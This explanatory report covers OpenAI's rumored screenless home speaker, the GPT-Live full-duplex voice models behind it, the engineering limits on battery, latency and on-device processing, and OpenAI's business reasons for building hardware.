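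## What do the later reports say about a screenless speaker?

OpenAI's first device will very probably be a portable, screenless speaker with a camera and some moving parts. This description comes from three 2026 reports, one by The Information in February and two by Bloomberg in July and August. All three rely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed any of the features. But the two newsrooms agree on the basics and seem to have had separate sources, so the evidence for the speaker is much better than the evidence for the earbud in the January leak.

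### The Information's account

On February 20, Stephanie Palazzolo and Qianer Liu reported in The Information that OpenAI had more than 200 people working on a family of devices, and that a smart speaker would come first. Two sources said the speaker would cost $200 to $300 and would let people buy things by recognizing their faces, much as Apple's Face ID does. Only one of them said its camera would also take in information about users and their surroundings, such as objects on a nearby table or conversations in the room. A camera can't record a conversation, so this person was presumably describing the camera and microphones together.

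The comparison with Face ID may refer only to what the feature does, not how it works. Apple's system projects infrared dots onto a face and measures its depth, which makes it hard to fool with a photograph. A speaker with only an ordinary camera would not protect a credit card well. Bloomberg later mentioned other sensors, one of which could measure depth, though nobody has reported that.

The Information also described a presentation from the summer of 2025 in which, according to heise online, executives said the device could observe users by video and prompt them to do things that would help them reach their goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a $200 to $300 smart speaker* gives the example of a suggestion to go to bed early before a big meeting. This is probably the most revealing part of the February report, because it covers how the device would behave as well as what it contains,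 but it is also the oldest. The team had dropped at least one prototype by November 2025, so the bedtime advice may belong to an abandoned design, though Bloomberg's later description of a "companion" suggests that the idea survived.

The Information said the family would also "possibly" include a smart lamp and smart glasses. The Decoder reported that the lamp existed as prototypes with no clear launch date. Reuters relayed that the glasses would probably not be ready for mass production until 2028. The Decoder also listed Sweetpea, the rumored earbud, among the team's projects, perhaps repeating its own January coverage.

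A prototype lamp is weak evidence that OpenAI will sell one. *Legendary Apple designer Jony Ive wants to fix our relationship* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in October 2025 that up to 20 gadgets were already under consideration, most of which will presumably never go on sale.

### Bloomberg's accounts

In July, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the speaker would have moving parts. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) says that these would move on their own, that the device would also have a rechargeable battery and a camera, and that OpenAI meant it as a personal companion for the home, not a conventional voice assistant. The movement would help the device feel "alive", according to Stuff. OpenAI also reportedly believed that a distinctive personality would set the product apart.

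Bloomberg's second report described moving components that show when the speaker is responding, and Notebookcheck understood this to mean that a motor moves part of the casing. The speaker is therefore unlikely to be a small robot that travels around the house, which some coverage could suggest by calling it "movable". The owner would carry it from room to room.

The second report, published on August 6, was the first to describe the speaker's shape. The device looks like a doughnut and is roughly the size of a hockey puck, so people can carry it around the home with one hand, according to The Star's *OpenAI's new device will be hockey puck-sized and cost over US$300* (2026), a syndicated copy of Bloomberg's story. Notebookcheck added that the hole serves as a grip and that the device is about 7.6 centimeters across. A regulation puck has the same width, so Notebookcheck probably converted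 Bloomberg's comparison into centimeters and did not have a measurement of the device.

9to5Mac reported that OpenAI had by then discussed a price of $300 to $400, about $100 more than The Information's range. High-quality metal and motors could explain the increase. The two newsrooms' sources may also have heard about different stages of the same discussion. OpenAI had apparently not settled on a price, so $350 is only a reasonable guess.

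Bloomberg's August report came at a convenient time for OpenAI. Apple had sued OpenAI in July, alleging that it stole trade secrets to develop its hardware. On the day of the report, OpenAI said it was "building something entirely new and different from anything at Apple", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300* (2026). Bloomberg wrote that the speaker "is not something Apple has come close to launching". Some MacRumors readers suspected that OpenAI had planted the story to help its case.

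If they were right, the description of the shape is more reliable, since OpenAI knows what its product looks like and would gain little from misdescribing something it is about to show. But OpenAI would also have had reason to play down any resemblance to Apple's work. MacRumors noted a possible resemblance to a tabletop robot with a motorized arm that Apple is developing, though Apple's robot also has a display and will not launch before 2027.

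Bloomberg reported in August that OpenAI still hoped to introduce the speaker in 2026 and start selling it in 2027. 9to5Mac cautioned that the outcome of Apple's lawsuit could change the schedule. This seems to be the last detailed report on the speaker before December. A few searches for coverage from September onward found nothing newer about its design or unveiling, although they could easily have missed a minor report. The new hardware news in November was about the phone.

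### The reported features

OpenAI did not respond to Reuters in February and, according to Outlook Business, declined to comment on its product plans in August. The last column of the table therefore contains little beyond a few general remarks by Altman.

| Feature | What it would reportedly do | Who reported it | Has OpenAI confirmed it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microphones and speakers | Let people talk with ChatGPT | Bloomberg, August | No |
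| Camera | Capture users and their surroundings; recognize a buyer's face | The Information; Bloomberg for the camera | No, but Altman wants "contextual awareness", which requires some kind of sensor |
| Moving parts | Show that the speaker is responding; give it personality | Bloomberg, July and August | No |
| Lights | Show that the speaker is listening | Bloomberg, August | No |
| Battery | Let people carry the speaker between rooms | Bloomberg, July and August | No |
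| Metal casing | Give it a "premium look" | Bloomberg, August | No |
| Smart-home control | Unclear | Notebookcheck calls it a smart home product | No |
| Memory of the user | Learn more about the user over time | Bloomberg, August | No, but Altman has talked about a device that knows what its owner has read and said |
| Price | $200 to $300, later $300 to $400 | The Information, then Bloomberg | No |

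The camera is the best supported of these features because both newsrooms reported it. Only The Information reported face recognition for purchases, and only Bloomberg reported the moving parts. Both reports could be accurate, since a person who worked on payments might know nothing about the motors. OpenAI could also have added or dropped either feature between February and August. MacRumors' account of the August report mentions neither face recognition nor control of lights, locks or appliances.

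The motor is an odd choice for Ive, whom Altman praised for removing everything the device did not need. It is probably there because the speaker has no screen. A phone can show on its screen that it has registered a question and is preparing an answer. This speaker would use lights to show the first and movement to show the second.

### How long could the battery last?

Bloomberg's sources expect people to use the speaker throughout the day, but its size limits how much it can do on battery power. A regulation hockey puck is 2.5 centimeters thick and has a volume of about 115 cubic centimeters, or roughly 100 with a hole wide enough for two fingers. A phone battery, which stores 15 to 20 watt-hours, would fill about a quarter of that space, leaving the rest for the loudspeaker, motor, camera and electronics.

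Such a battery can supply about 1 watt for 16 waking hours. That is probably enough for microphones that wait for speech and for a few dozen short conversations, but probably not for sending video over Wi-Fi all day. Wireless security cameras run for months on a battery because they sleep until something moves, and OpenAI's device might do the same.

So a speaker of this size could observe its owner continuously only if it spent much of the day on a charger. Otherwise the camera would have to be off most of the time, and the device would miss much of what it needs to give the well-timed advice the executives described.

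### A question in the kitchen

Suppose a woman making dinner wants to know whether she has everything for a curry. The reports support some of the steps below, and the rest are guesses.

1. She puts two fingers through the hole, picks up the speaker in the living room and sets it down on the kitchen counter. Reported.
2. She asks her question. The microphones pick up her voice, and lights show that the speaker is listening. Reported, but nobody has said whether she must use a wake word first, as with most smart speakers.
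3. The camera captures the food on the counter. Reported in general terms, since The Information's source mentioned objects on a table. It is a guess that the camera would wait for her question.
4. The speaker sends the sound and the picture to OpenAI's servers, where a model works out an answer. Inferred.
5. ChatGPT tells her that she is missing coconut milk, and part of the casing moves as it does so. Reported, except for what the movement looks like.
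6. The answer leaves out peanuts because she said last month that her son is allergic to them. Inferred from the report that the device would learn about its user.
7. She asks for coconut milk, and the speaker checks her face before placing the order. The face check is reported. The choice of shop, and whether she would hear the price first, are unknown.
8. Late that evening, the speaker suggests that she go to bed because she has an early meeting. Reported as an example of what the device might do. It is a guess that it would get the time of the meeting from her calendar.

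The third step may be harder than it sounds. If the speaker lies flat, its camera is at most 2.5 centimeters above the counter and points across it. A bag of rice would hide everything behind it, and the camera could not see into a bowl or a pan. A phone does better because its owner can point it. The speaker's motor could lift or tilt the camera, which would be a more practical use of the moving parts than giving the device personality, but no report says the motor does this.

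### What is still unknown

The reports do not establish where the processing happens. OpenAI's servers probably do most of it, because the project's reported trouble with computing capacity, which Built In also mentions, would matter much less if each speaker ran its own model. The speaker could still handle small jobs itself, such as detecting that someone has started to speak. Matching faces on the device would also be more private, since the image would not have to leave the house.

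It is also unclear whether buyers will need a subscription, which could matter more than the difference between the two reported price ranges. A $20 monthly fee, for example, would add $480 over two years, more than the highest reported price for the speaker. OpenAI could instead include some ChatGPT use in the purchase price and charge only heavy users extra.

Nobody has reported how an owner would turn off the camera. OpenAI could fit a sliding cover, a switch that cuts the power, or only a setting in an app. A visitor could see that a cover was closed but would have to trust that a setting had turned the camera off. The speaker would reportedly have lights that show when it is listening, but it is unclear whether they would also show when the camera is on.

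The United States is the obvious place for OpenAI to start selling the speaker, and the reported prices are all in US dollars. The Codex keypad, the only hardware OpenAI has sold so far, is a poor guide to where it would sell a household speaker because the keypad is an accessory for programmers. Some countries restrict the collection of biometric data much more than others, so face recognition could delay the speaker outside the United States or force OpenAI to sell a version without it.

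### Is it calmer than a phone?

Altman and Ive want a device that is more peaceful than a phone, and much of the reported hardware fits that aim. The speaker has no screen, so there is no feed to scroll through. It stays at home, and people can leave it in another room when they want to ignore it. They can also ask it about the weather without picking up a phone, which they may then keep using for 20 minutes. If the proactive features work, the speaker could replace a dozen reminders with one well-chosen remark in the evening.

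But a speaker that talks without being asked interrupts everyone in the room, while a phone can lie silent and face down, and its notifications mostly bother its owner. People can't skim speech the way they skim text, and moving parts also attract attention. Many adults would be irritated if a machine told them to go to bed, even if the advice was good. The speaker's owner would also still have a phone that keeps buzzing.

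Both readings are reasonable, but the second is somewhat stronger on the present evidence. The speaker would be calm if it only answered questions, but so would an ordinary smart speaker that costs much less. OpenAI's device reportedly differs in its personality, movement and unprompted suggestions, which are also the features most likely to make it a nuisance. Altman's answer is that it would stay quiet when it should. Buyers could test that within a week by counting how often it spoke up without being asked and how often they were glad it did.

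## How does a voice-first device work, and why did OpenAI rebuild its audio models?

People use a voice-first device mainly by speaking and listening. With no screen to fall back on, the device has to recognize a spoken question and quickly start a sensible answer, often while other people are talking. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's voice models were not good enough for this, so the company merged several teams to rebuild them. In July 2026 it released the main result, GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. DeepLearning.AI's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the planned speaker will rely entirely on GPT-Live, so the device is unlikely to be much better than these models.

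### The audio team merger

The Information first reported around the start of 2026 that OpenAI had combined several engineering, product and research teams over the previous two months to work on audio, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI merges internal teams to fix audio AI accuracy gap*. Kundan Kumar, a researcher formerly at the chatbot company Character.AI, led the effort. The Star's *OpenAI may want users to start interacting with AI* (2026) also named Ben Newhouse, who led product research, and Jackie Shannon, a product manager for ChatGPT.

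Axon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reorganizes some teams to build audio-based AI hardware products* that OpenAI's researchers believed the audio models lagged behind the text models in both accuracy and speed. This is a bigger problem on a screenless device than on a phone, because a user who gets a poor spoken answer can't type the question instead.

Neglect probably explains part of the gap. Willison (2026), a programmer who had early access to GPT-Live, noted that ChatGPT's previous voice mode used a model from the era of GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. So until July 2026, people who talked to ChatGPT got a much older model than people who typed.

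The new model was supposed to sound more natural and emotional, give more accurate answers and handle back-and-forth conversation in real time. OpenAI aimed to release it in the first quarter of 2026, and Axon described it as an intentional step toward the hardware. GPT-Live fits the description well, but OpenAI released it on July 8, more than three months after the quarter ended. That delay alone did not necessarily hold up the device, because OpenAI had already said the device would not ship before the end of February 2027.

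Everything known about the merger traces back to The Information's report, but OpenAI's later publications are consistent with it. In August, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) wrote in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the company had built the new system in six months, so most of that work would have taken place soon after the merger.

### Two ways to answer a spoken question

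Suppose someone asks, "Can I still catch the 6:15?" The older way to answer is a cascade, in which several models work one after another:

1. A small model called a turn detector decides, mostly from silence, that the user has finished speaking.
2. A speech-to-text model turns the recording into words.
3. A language model reads the words and writes a reply.
4. A text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud.

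The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). In this design, the third step can use the best text model available, and engineers can read everything that passes between the steps. If the system mistakenly gives an answer about the 6:50 train, the transcript shows whether the speech-to-text model or the language model got the time wrong. A safety filter can also check the whole reply before the user hears it.

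But a transcript leaves out how the person spoke. A panicked question about the 6:15 and an idle one produce the same text, so nothing in the transcript indicates that the first needs a faster or shorter answer. Mistakes also carry over to later steps. If "6:15" is transcribed as "6:50", the language model can't check the recording.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without converting it to text first. It encodes sound as a stream of numerical codes, predicts the codes of a spoken reply, and converts those back into sound. The codes preserve tone and pace, and the user doesn't have to wait for separate transcription and synthesis steps. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which came after the original cascade, worked this way, but it still depended on a turn detector, so the user and the model had to take turns speaking.

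Speech-to-speech models have tended to reason less well than text models. One likely cause is that companies have far more written text than recorded speech to train on. Another is that people expect an immediate answer, which leaves little time for reasoning. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports results for GPT-Realtime-2, a speech-to-speech model that OpenAI released for developers in May 2026. With minimal reasoning effort, the model scored 71.8 percent on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions. With high effort it scored 96.6 percent, but the time it took to produce audio rose from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds. OpenAI still had to trade speed for accuracy, and a conversational device needs both.

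Speech-to-speech models are also harder to check, because they don't convert the audio to text along the way. An engineer who wants a transcript has to produce one separately, and it may not match what the model responded to.

### Where the time goes

The figures in this table are illustrative round numbers, in milliseconds, and don't come from any OpenAI product.

| Step | Cascade | Turn-based speech-to-speech | Full-duplex |
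| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide that the user has stopped | 500 | 500 | No separate step |
| Transcribe the speech | 150 | None | None |
| Produce the first word of the reply | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Turn the reply into speech | 150 | None | None |
| Send data over the network | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,000 | 500 |

In human conversation, the gap between turns is typically about 200 milliseconds. The cascade in the table takes more than six times as long. People manage such short gaps because they can usually predict how a sentence will end and prepare their reply before it does.

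Engineers can reduce a cascade's delay by overlapping its steps. The speech-to-text model can start transcribing while the user is still talking, and the text-to-speech model can start on the first few words of a reply before the language model has generated the rest.

The wait at the beginning is harder to shorten. With a limit of 500 milliseconds, the system will interrupt anyone who pauses for longer than that mid-sentence, as people often do when trying to remember a name. Raising the limit to a full second would prevent many of these interruptions but add half a second to every reply. Uberti and Malkani described the same tradeoff between cutting the user off and responding sluggishly. The much larger language model could start only once the turn detector had decided that the user had finished.

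### What full-duplex changes

A full-duplex model listens continuously, even while it speaks, and chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. Silence is one of its possible outputs, so it can wait for a user to remember a name without needing a timer. It can also make short listening sounds such as "mhmm", which engineers call backchannels.

DeepLearning.AI's article traces full-duplex speech models back to Moshi, which the French lab Kyutai released in 2024, and notes that Nvidia released an open-weights model based on Moshi in January 2026. OpenAI's contribution was bringing the technology to ChatGPT users around the world.

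A full-duplex model still has to determine whether a pause is the end of a question, so the same article's claim that full-duplex makes this guess "redundant" is overstated. The guess is now made by a larger model instead of a small detector, and the larger model can use the words and intonation as well as the silence. A wrong guess also does less harm, because a model that starts speaking too early can detect that the user is still talking and stop.

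Measurements support this more modest view. Agora, a company that sells infrastructure for voice applications, timed ChatGPT from the end of the user's speech to the first audible reply. The original cascade took about five seconds. GPT-Live's median was 205 milliseconds faster than Advanced Voice Mode's. According to Agora, the slowest tenth of Advanced Voice Mode's replies took at least 2,318 milliseconds, nearly double its median, which implies a median of about 1.2 seconds. GPT-Live's median would then be about 1 second, or five times the gap between speakers in human conversation.

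The bigger improvement was in consistency. Nine out of ten GPT-Live replies began no more than 104 milliseconds after its median response time, so users rarely had to wonder whether it had heard them. That probably matters more than the 205 milliseconds. People can get used to a steady one-second delay, but if it varies from one second to more than two, they start repeating themselves just as the answer arrives.

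These times are slower than the average OpenAI reported for an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* gave an average audio response time of 320 milliseconds, which it called similar to that of people in conversation. The most likely explanation is that this figure left out some of the delay a user experiences, such as the turn detector's wait and the trip across the network. OpenAI did not publish latency figures for GPT-Live when it launched the model in ChatGPT.

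### One model talks and another reasons

To let GPT-Live give good answers without long silences, OpenAI split the work between two models. A voice model handles the conversation and passes questions that need a web search or careful reasoning to a stronger text model. The voice model can keep talking while the text model works, then bring the result into the conversation. At launch the text model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it would switch to newer models as they came out.

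OpenAI can again improve the answers without retraining the voice, as it could with the cascade. Hard questions can still take a while to answer, and Uberti and Malkani acknowledged that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". To save time, OpenAI's servers prepare the text model and load the conversation so far at the start of a voice session, before anyone asks a question that needs the text model. If a search still takes 15 seconds, the voice model has to fill the time with small talk or stay quiet.

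Full-duplex speech also makes record-keeping difficult. ChatGPT's message history and parts of its safety system rely on separate messages, but in a live conversation the user and ChatGPT may talk at once. Uberti and Malkani explained that a server therefore reconstructs the turns from partial transcripts and timing. The wording of the newest message, and even who is recorded as saying it, can change as more audio arrives. The history a user sees might be more orderly than the actual conversation.

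The safety checks run while the model speaks. They can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken warning or end the conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). But they may catch a bad sentence only after the user has heard the beginning of it. A cascade could avoid this by holding back the whole reply until it has been checked, but the user would wait longer.

GPT-Live-1 did better than Advanced Voice Mode on most of OpenAI's safety tests. On difficult prompts about self-harm, for example, it scored 98 percent against 72 percent. But almost any different model would look better than the older ones on these tests because of how the questions were chosen. OpenAI says it built one set around cases the older models had handled badly and aimed the other at areas where it expected them to do worst.

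### The voice models of 2026 and their results

OpenAI released two main series of voice models in 2026. GPT-Realtime is for developers building products such as telephone agents. In May, OpenAI launched GPT-Realtime-2 alongside a translation model and a live transcription model (eWeek, *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling*, 2026). Transcription models are a component of cascades, so OpenAI was still selling a part for them two months before it replaced ChatGPT's voice system.

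OpenAI first released GPT-Live in ChatGPT, with GPT-Live-1 as the default for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. Developers got GPT-Live-1 on September 10. An update, GPT-Live-1.1, reached the Plus and Pro plans on October 15 and developers on November 19, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) reported. The update improved pronunciation in several languages and recognition of letters and digits, and it kept the voice more consistent when switching languages.

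The GPT-Realtime-2 comparisons in the table come from Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2, Real-Time Translation and Whisper Audio APIs*. Most of the GPT-Live comparisons come from DeepLearning.AI, and the last one comes from OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

| Model | Test | Result | Earlier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Big Bench Audio: spoken reasoning questions | 96.6% | 81.4% (GPT-Realtime-1.5) |
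| GPT-Realtime-2 | Audio MultiChallenge: spoken conversations over several turns | 48.5% | 34.7% (GPT-Realtime-1.5) |
| GPT-Live-1 | GPQA: graduate-level science | 84.2% | 45.3% (Advanced Voice Mode) |
| GPT-Live-1 | BrowseComp: hard web searches | 75.2% | 0.7% (Advanced Voice Mode) |
| GPT-Live-1 | Human preference | Preferred 75.7% of the time | Advanced Voice Mode |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | Human preference | Preferred 69.2% of the time | Advanced Voice Mode |
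| GPT-Live-1 | Full Duplex Bench: pauses, turns, interruptions and backchannels | 30 points higher | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |

The science and search results are the most dramatic, but they reveal the least about voice because GPT-Live-1 passed the hard work to GPT-5.5. They mainly show that a 2026 text model beats a voice model from the GPT-4o era. They also show that the voice model can hand over a question and report the answer without distorting it.

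The preference figures are more informative about conversation. Raters compared the models in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, and roughly a quarter of the time they did not prefer GPT-Live-1, even though the other model was so old. OpenAI did not include rival companies' models in the July comparisons.

The gain on Full Duplex Bench is large, but a full-duplex model should do well on a test of full-duplex behavior. In September OpenAI also reported that GPT-Live-1, working with GPT-6 Astra, ranked first on Tau3, which tests voice agents on complete customer-service tasks. The language-learning company Speak found that the model interrupted learners almost 80 percent less often than previous turn-based systems. Speak is a customer, and OpenAI chose to publish its result, but this use is demanding because language learners pause a lot.

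### How voice models handle messy speech

Real users hesitate and change their minds halfway through a request. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from National Taiwan University and Nvidia, tested how six voice systems, including one traditional cascade, handle such speech. The researchers used only recordings of real people and labeled five kinds of disfluency. The tasks covered four domains, and each request required a chain of calls to other software, as when an assistant looks up a flight and then books it.

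GPT-Realtime did best, but it completed only 60 percent of the tasks on its first attempt. It also interrupted least often, at a rate of 13.5 percent. Lin and colleagues measured the shortest delay, 4.25 seconds, for Google's Gemini Live 3.1. That is far longer than in ordinary conversation, presumably because the system had to use tools before it could answer. Gemini Live 3.1 also missed its turn most often, responding in only 78 percent of cases.

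As this result shows, speed rankings can mislead, because a system can have the shortest average delay and still leave more than a fifth of requests unanswered. The study came out in April 2026, three months before GPT-Live, so its 60 percent figure is out of date as a measure of OpenAI's abilities. The September release included results for GPT-Live-1 on the same kind of hesitant requests, with a text model choosing the tool calls.

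### A room is harder than a phone

Most people who talk to ChatGPT hold a phone near their mouth or wear earphones. Speech is harder to pick up from across a kitchen, so a system that works well on phones may not work as well in a countertop speaker.

To stop talking when its owner interrupts, the device must pick up a voice from across the room while its own loudspeaker is playing. If the loudspeaker is 4 centimeters from a microphone and the owner is 2.4 meters away, the device's voice will be about 36 decibels louder at the microphone, assuming both voices are equally loud at the source. Software can remove most of this sound because the device has a copy of the signal it is playing and can subtract it. The device will reportedly also have a motor, whose noise is harder to subtract because it isn't part of that signal.

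The device also has to distinguish interruptions from encouragement. Someone who mutters "right" during a long answer usually wants the device to continue. Full Duplex Bench includes such cases, and they are a good reason to use one model that processes both sides of the conversation. How often the device should make listening sounds of its own is a matter of taste, and OpenAI lets developers ask for frequent ones or forbid them.

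OpenAI says that GPT-Live is better at focusing on the user's voice when there is traffic or nearby conversation. On a phone, the user's voice is normally the loudest. In a kitchen, the television may be louder than the person asking the question, and two people may be equally close to the device. The device then has to work out from the words whether someone is talking to it. "Can you pass the salt?" is clearly meant for a person, but "What time does it start?" could be meant for a person or the device.

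Telling speakers apart involves two tasks. A device needs to detect that different people are speaking to follow a family conversation, and it needs to recognize a particular person before it reads out that person's messages. The turn-reconstruction system that Uberti and Malkani describe handles a user and an assistant, so a family of four would need something more. Speaker identification and impersonation were also among the risks that OpenAI's testers probed before GPT-Live was released. The reported camera might help identify people by their faces when they are in view.

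A wake word is a phrase, such as a product's name, that a user says to make a device start listening for a request. A small model on the device continuously checks the last second or two of sound, which the device then overwrites. When the model finds a match, the device sends what follows to a server. If the model checks 10 times a second for 16 hours a day, it makes 576,000 checks, so even one error in 100,000 would wake the device by mistake nearly six times a day. A stricter detector would make fewer of these mistakes but miss more real requests. OpenAI could use a button instead, though that would be awkward for someone who has wet hands or is across the room.

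GPT-Live can decide when to speak during a conversation, but deciding when to start one is a different problem. If the device could offer a suggestion at 50 moments in a day, and its owner would welcome only two of them, judging each moment correctly 90 percent of the time would produce about two welcome remarks and five unwelcome ones. To make fewer than one unwelcome remark a day, the device would have to stay quiet at 98 percent of the other 48 moments. Altman's promise of a peaceful device depends on this ability, but no published test of GPT-Live measures it.

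### What can run on the device

The simplest jobs are best done on the device because they run constantly. Detecting a wake word, removing the loudspeaker's sound from the microphone signal and noticing that someone has entered the room all take little computing power. Sending every sound in the house to a server would take more energy and be much less private. The device could probably also handle timers and volume changes locally, so it would still be slightly useful when the internet connection fails.

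GPT-Live runs on OpenAI's servers, but a smaller full-duplex model might fit on a device. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes. If it reads all of them 12.5 times a second, the device must move about 44 gigabytes of data per second. By a rough calculation, that would use nearly 2 watts for the memory alone. A small battery couldn't supply that much power all day, but the memory would use only about 1 watt-hour in half an hour of conversation.

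Power is therefore no obstacle to running short conversations on the device, but answer quality is. According to the system card, even GPT-Live-1 is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests, which is why it hands difficult questions to a more capable model. A model small enough to run on a speaker would have to do so more often, so the conversation would depend on a server anyway.

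Before the launch, OpenAI copied a small share of real voice sessions to the new system without letting users hear the results. Uberti and Malkani reported that sessions could slow down when they were sent to distant servers, and that moving the computing closer to users helped. They also found problems that appeared only in long sessions, as memory filled up. OpenAI now uses a second copy of the model to condense the record of a long conversation while the first keeps talking, then switches between them. This would matter more for a household device than for an app that people open for 10 minutes.

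Connection time matters too, because a sleeping device has to open a session when somebody speaks. OpenAI cut the setup needed to start sending audio from six network round trips to one. If each round trip takes 40 milliseconds, that saves 200 milliseconds, about as long as the gap between turns in human conversation.

Price is another reason to keep the device asleep. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists a price for developers of $0.05 per minute, with the text model extra. At that rate, a 16-hour session would cost $48. In November OpenAI added a standby mode that pauses the model after 5 to 60 seconds of silence and costs $0.02 per minute, but 16 hours on standby would still cost about $19. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than these retail prices, but the prices still make it very unlikely that the speaker will keep GPT-Live running all day. Standby mode also ends only when someone speaks,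 so a separate program would have to wake the model to give an unprompted reminder.

GPT-Live cannot yet make full use of a camera, either. Neither GPT-Live-1 nor GPT-Live-1.1 accepts images or video directly, so another model has to process a picture and describe it to GPT-Live. That would be enough for a question about the food on a counter, but too slow and clumsy for following a cook's hands through a recipe. OpenAI said in July that it was working on live video for GPT-Live in ChatGPT. In the meantime, users who wanted video had to use the older voice modes.

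## Why does OpenAI want its own hardware when ChatGPT already runs on phones?

OpenAI probably wants its own hardware mainly because Apple and Google control the phones on which people use ChatGPT. Outside analysts and Tony Fadell, the former Apple executive, make this argument, but OpenAI has not. Altman and Ive talk instead about a calmer and simpler way to use AI. Sales of the device would matter much less, at least at first, since ten million speakers at $300 each would bring in about as much as OpenAI now takes in every three weeks.

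### "Practical adoption"

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's focus for 2026 was "practical adoption", by which she meant closing the gap between what AI can do and what people, companies and countries use it for every day. For example, someone might only correct emails with a model that could also plan their household budget. OpenAI published the piece the day before Lehane spoke in Davos. Friar saw the most immediate opportunities in health, science and business. Later that month, she described a "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value companies get from it, as Estrada (2026) reported in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*.

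The gap matters to OpenAI's finances because people who find more uses for ChatGPT are presumably more willing to pay for it. In July, Friar wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work.

Advertising is part of this plan. Friar argued that people often use ChatGPT to decide what to buy or where to go, and that a relevant offer helps them at that point. Ads also help pay for the free version, which keeps users who would never subscribe.

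It is less clear where devices fit. Lehane listed them among OpenAI's attractions for the year, but Friar's January essay does not mention a consumer device. A kitchen speaker could help with adoption by letting people use ChatGPT while their hands are busy. That link is an inference, though, and OpenAI doesn't need a speaker to sell more AI to hospitals, laboratories or businesses.

### How advertising came to ChatGPT

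In December 2024 an OpenAI representative said the company had no current plans for ads, according to Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024). Thirteen months later OpenAI announced a test of ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Labeled ads would appear below answers for logged-in American adults who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive plans would stay free of ads. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

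The ad test began on February 9, 2026, and passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). OpenAI then expanded to other countries and let small businesses buy ads directly. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company reported that annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by August 31. By September 24, OpenAI listed 63 countries for advertisers, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026). In early December, Friar put the annualized figure at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

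An annualized figure is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, so OpenAI had not earned $3 billion from ads. If growth was steady between the published figures, ads had brought in roughly $600 million by early December.

OpenAI's ad sales are well behind plan. The company had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even on the generous assumption that sales jumped to each new level right after the previous announcement and then stayed at the Cyber Monday pace through December, the total for 2026 would be only about $1.2 billion.

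Days before the August announcement, some advertising agencies were also complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI responded with an example it had chosen itself, an online retailer that made three times what it spent.

### What Apple keeps from OpenAI

Fadell, who later founded the smart-home company Nest Labs, gave Edwards the most specific explanation for the device. AI answers better and faster when it has more contextual data, meaning what sensors record about a user's surroundings. Phones have the necessary sensors, but Fadell said OpenAI "cannot get contextual information out of the phone" because of Apple's privacy rules. So OpenAI has to put the same microphones, cameras and location sensors into its own product. Fadell expects "a stripped-out smartphone without a screen" that sends its data through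 the owner's phone to AI agents.

Fadell overstates how much Apple blocks, but he is right about the limits that matter most. An iPhone app can use the camera, microphone and location if the user agrees, and people already point their phone's camera at things, such as a plant they want ChatGPT to identify. However, Apple doesn't let an app keep the camera running in the background all day or read the messages in other apps, so ChatGPT can't notice that a user has left their keys on the kitchen table. Altman's vision of a device that understands a person's whole life depends on having this continuous video and access to messages.

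Fadell's argument fits a phone or a wearable better than the reported speaker, which would stay at home while its owner commuted, worked at the office or went shopping. It is similar to Ming-Chi Kuo's case for an OpenAI phone, and is most useful for explaining why OpenAI wants a whole family of devices.

He also thinks OpenAI wants to move some processing from its servers to its users' devices, and that Apple might not let it use iPhones and Macs for this. The move would save OpenAI money, since customers pay for the chips and electricity. But this is a weak reason to build a speaker, because app developers can already run small models on an iPhone while the app is open, and a phone has a bigger battery and probably a better chip than a small speaker.

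### Depending on Apple and Google

On phones, OpenAI relies on Apple, which is suing it, and Google, which makes Android and has a competing chatbot. Apple built ChatGPT into its own software about two years ago, but by October 2026 the two companies were in court, and a judge was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction over its trade secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

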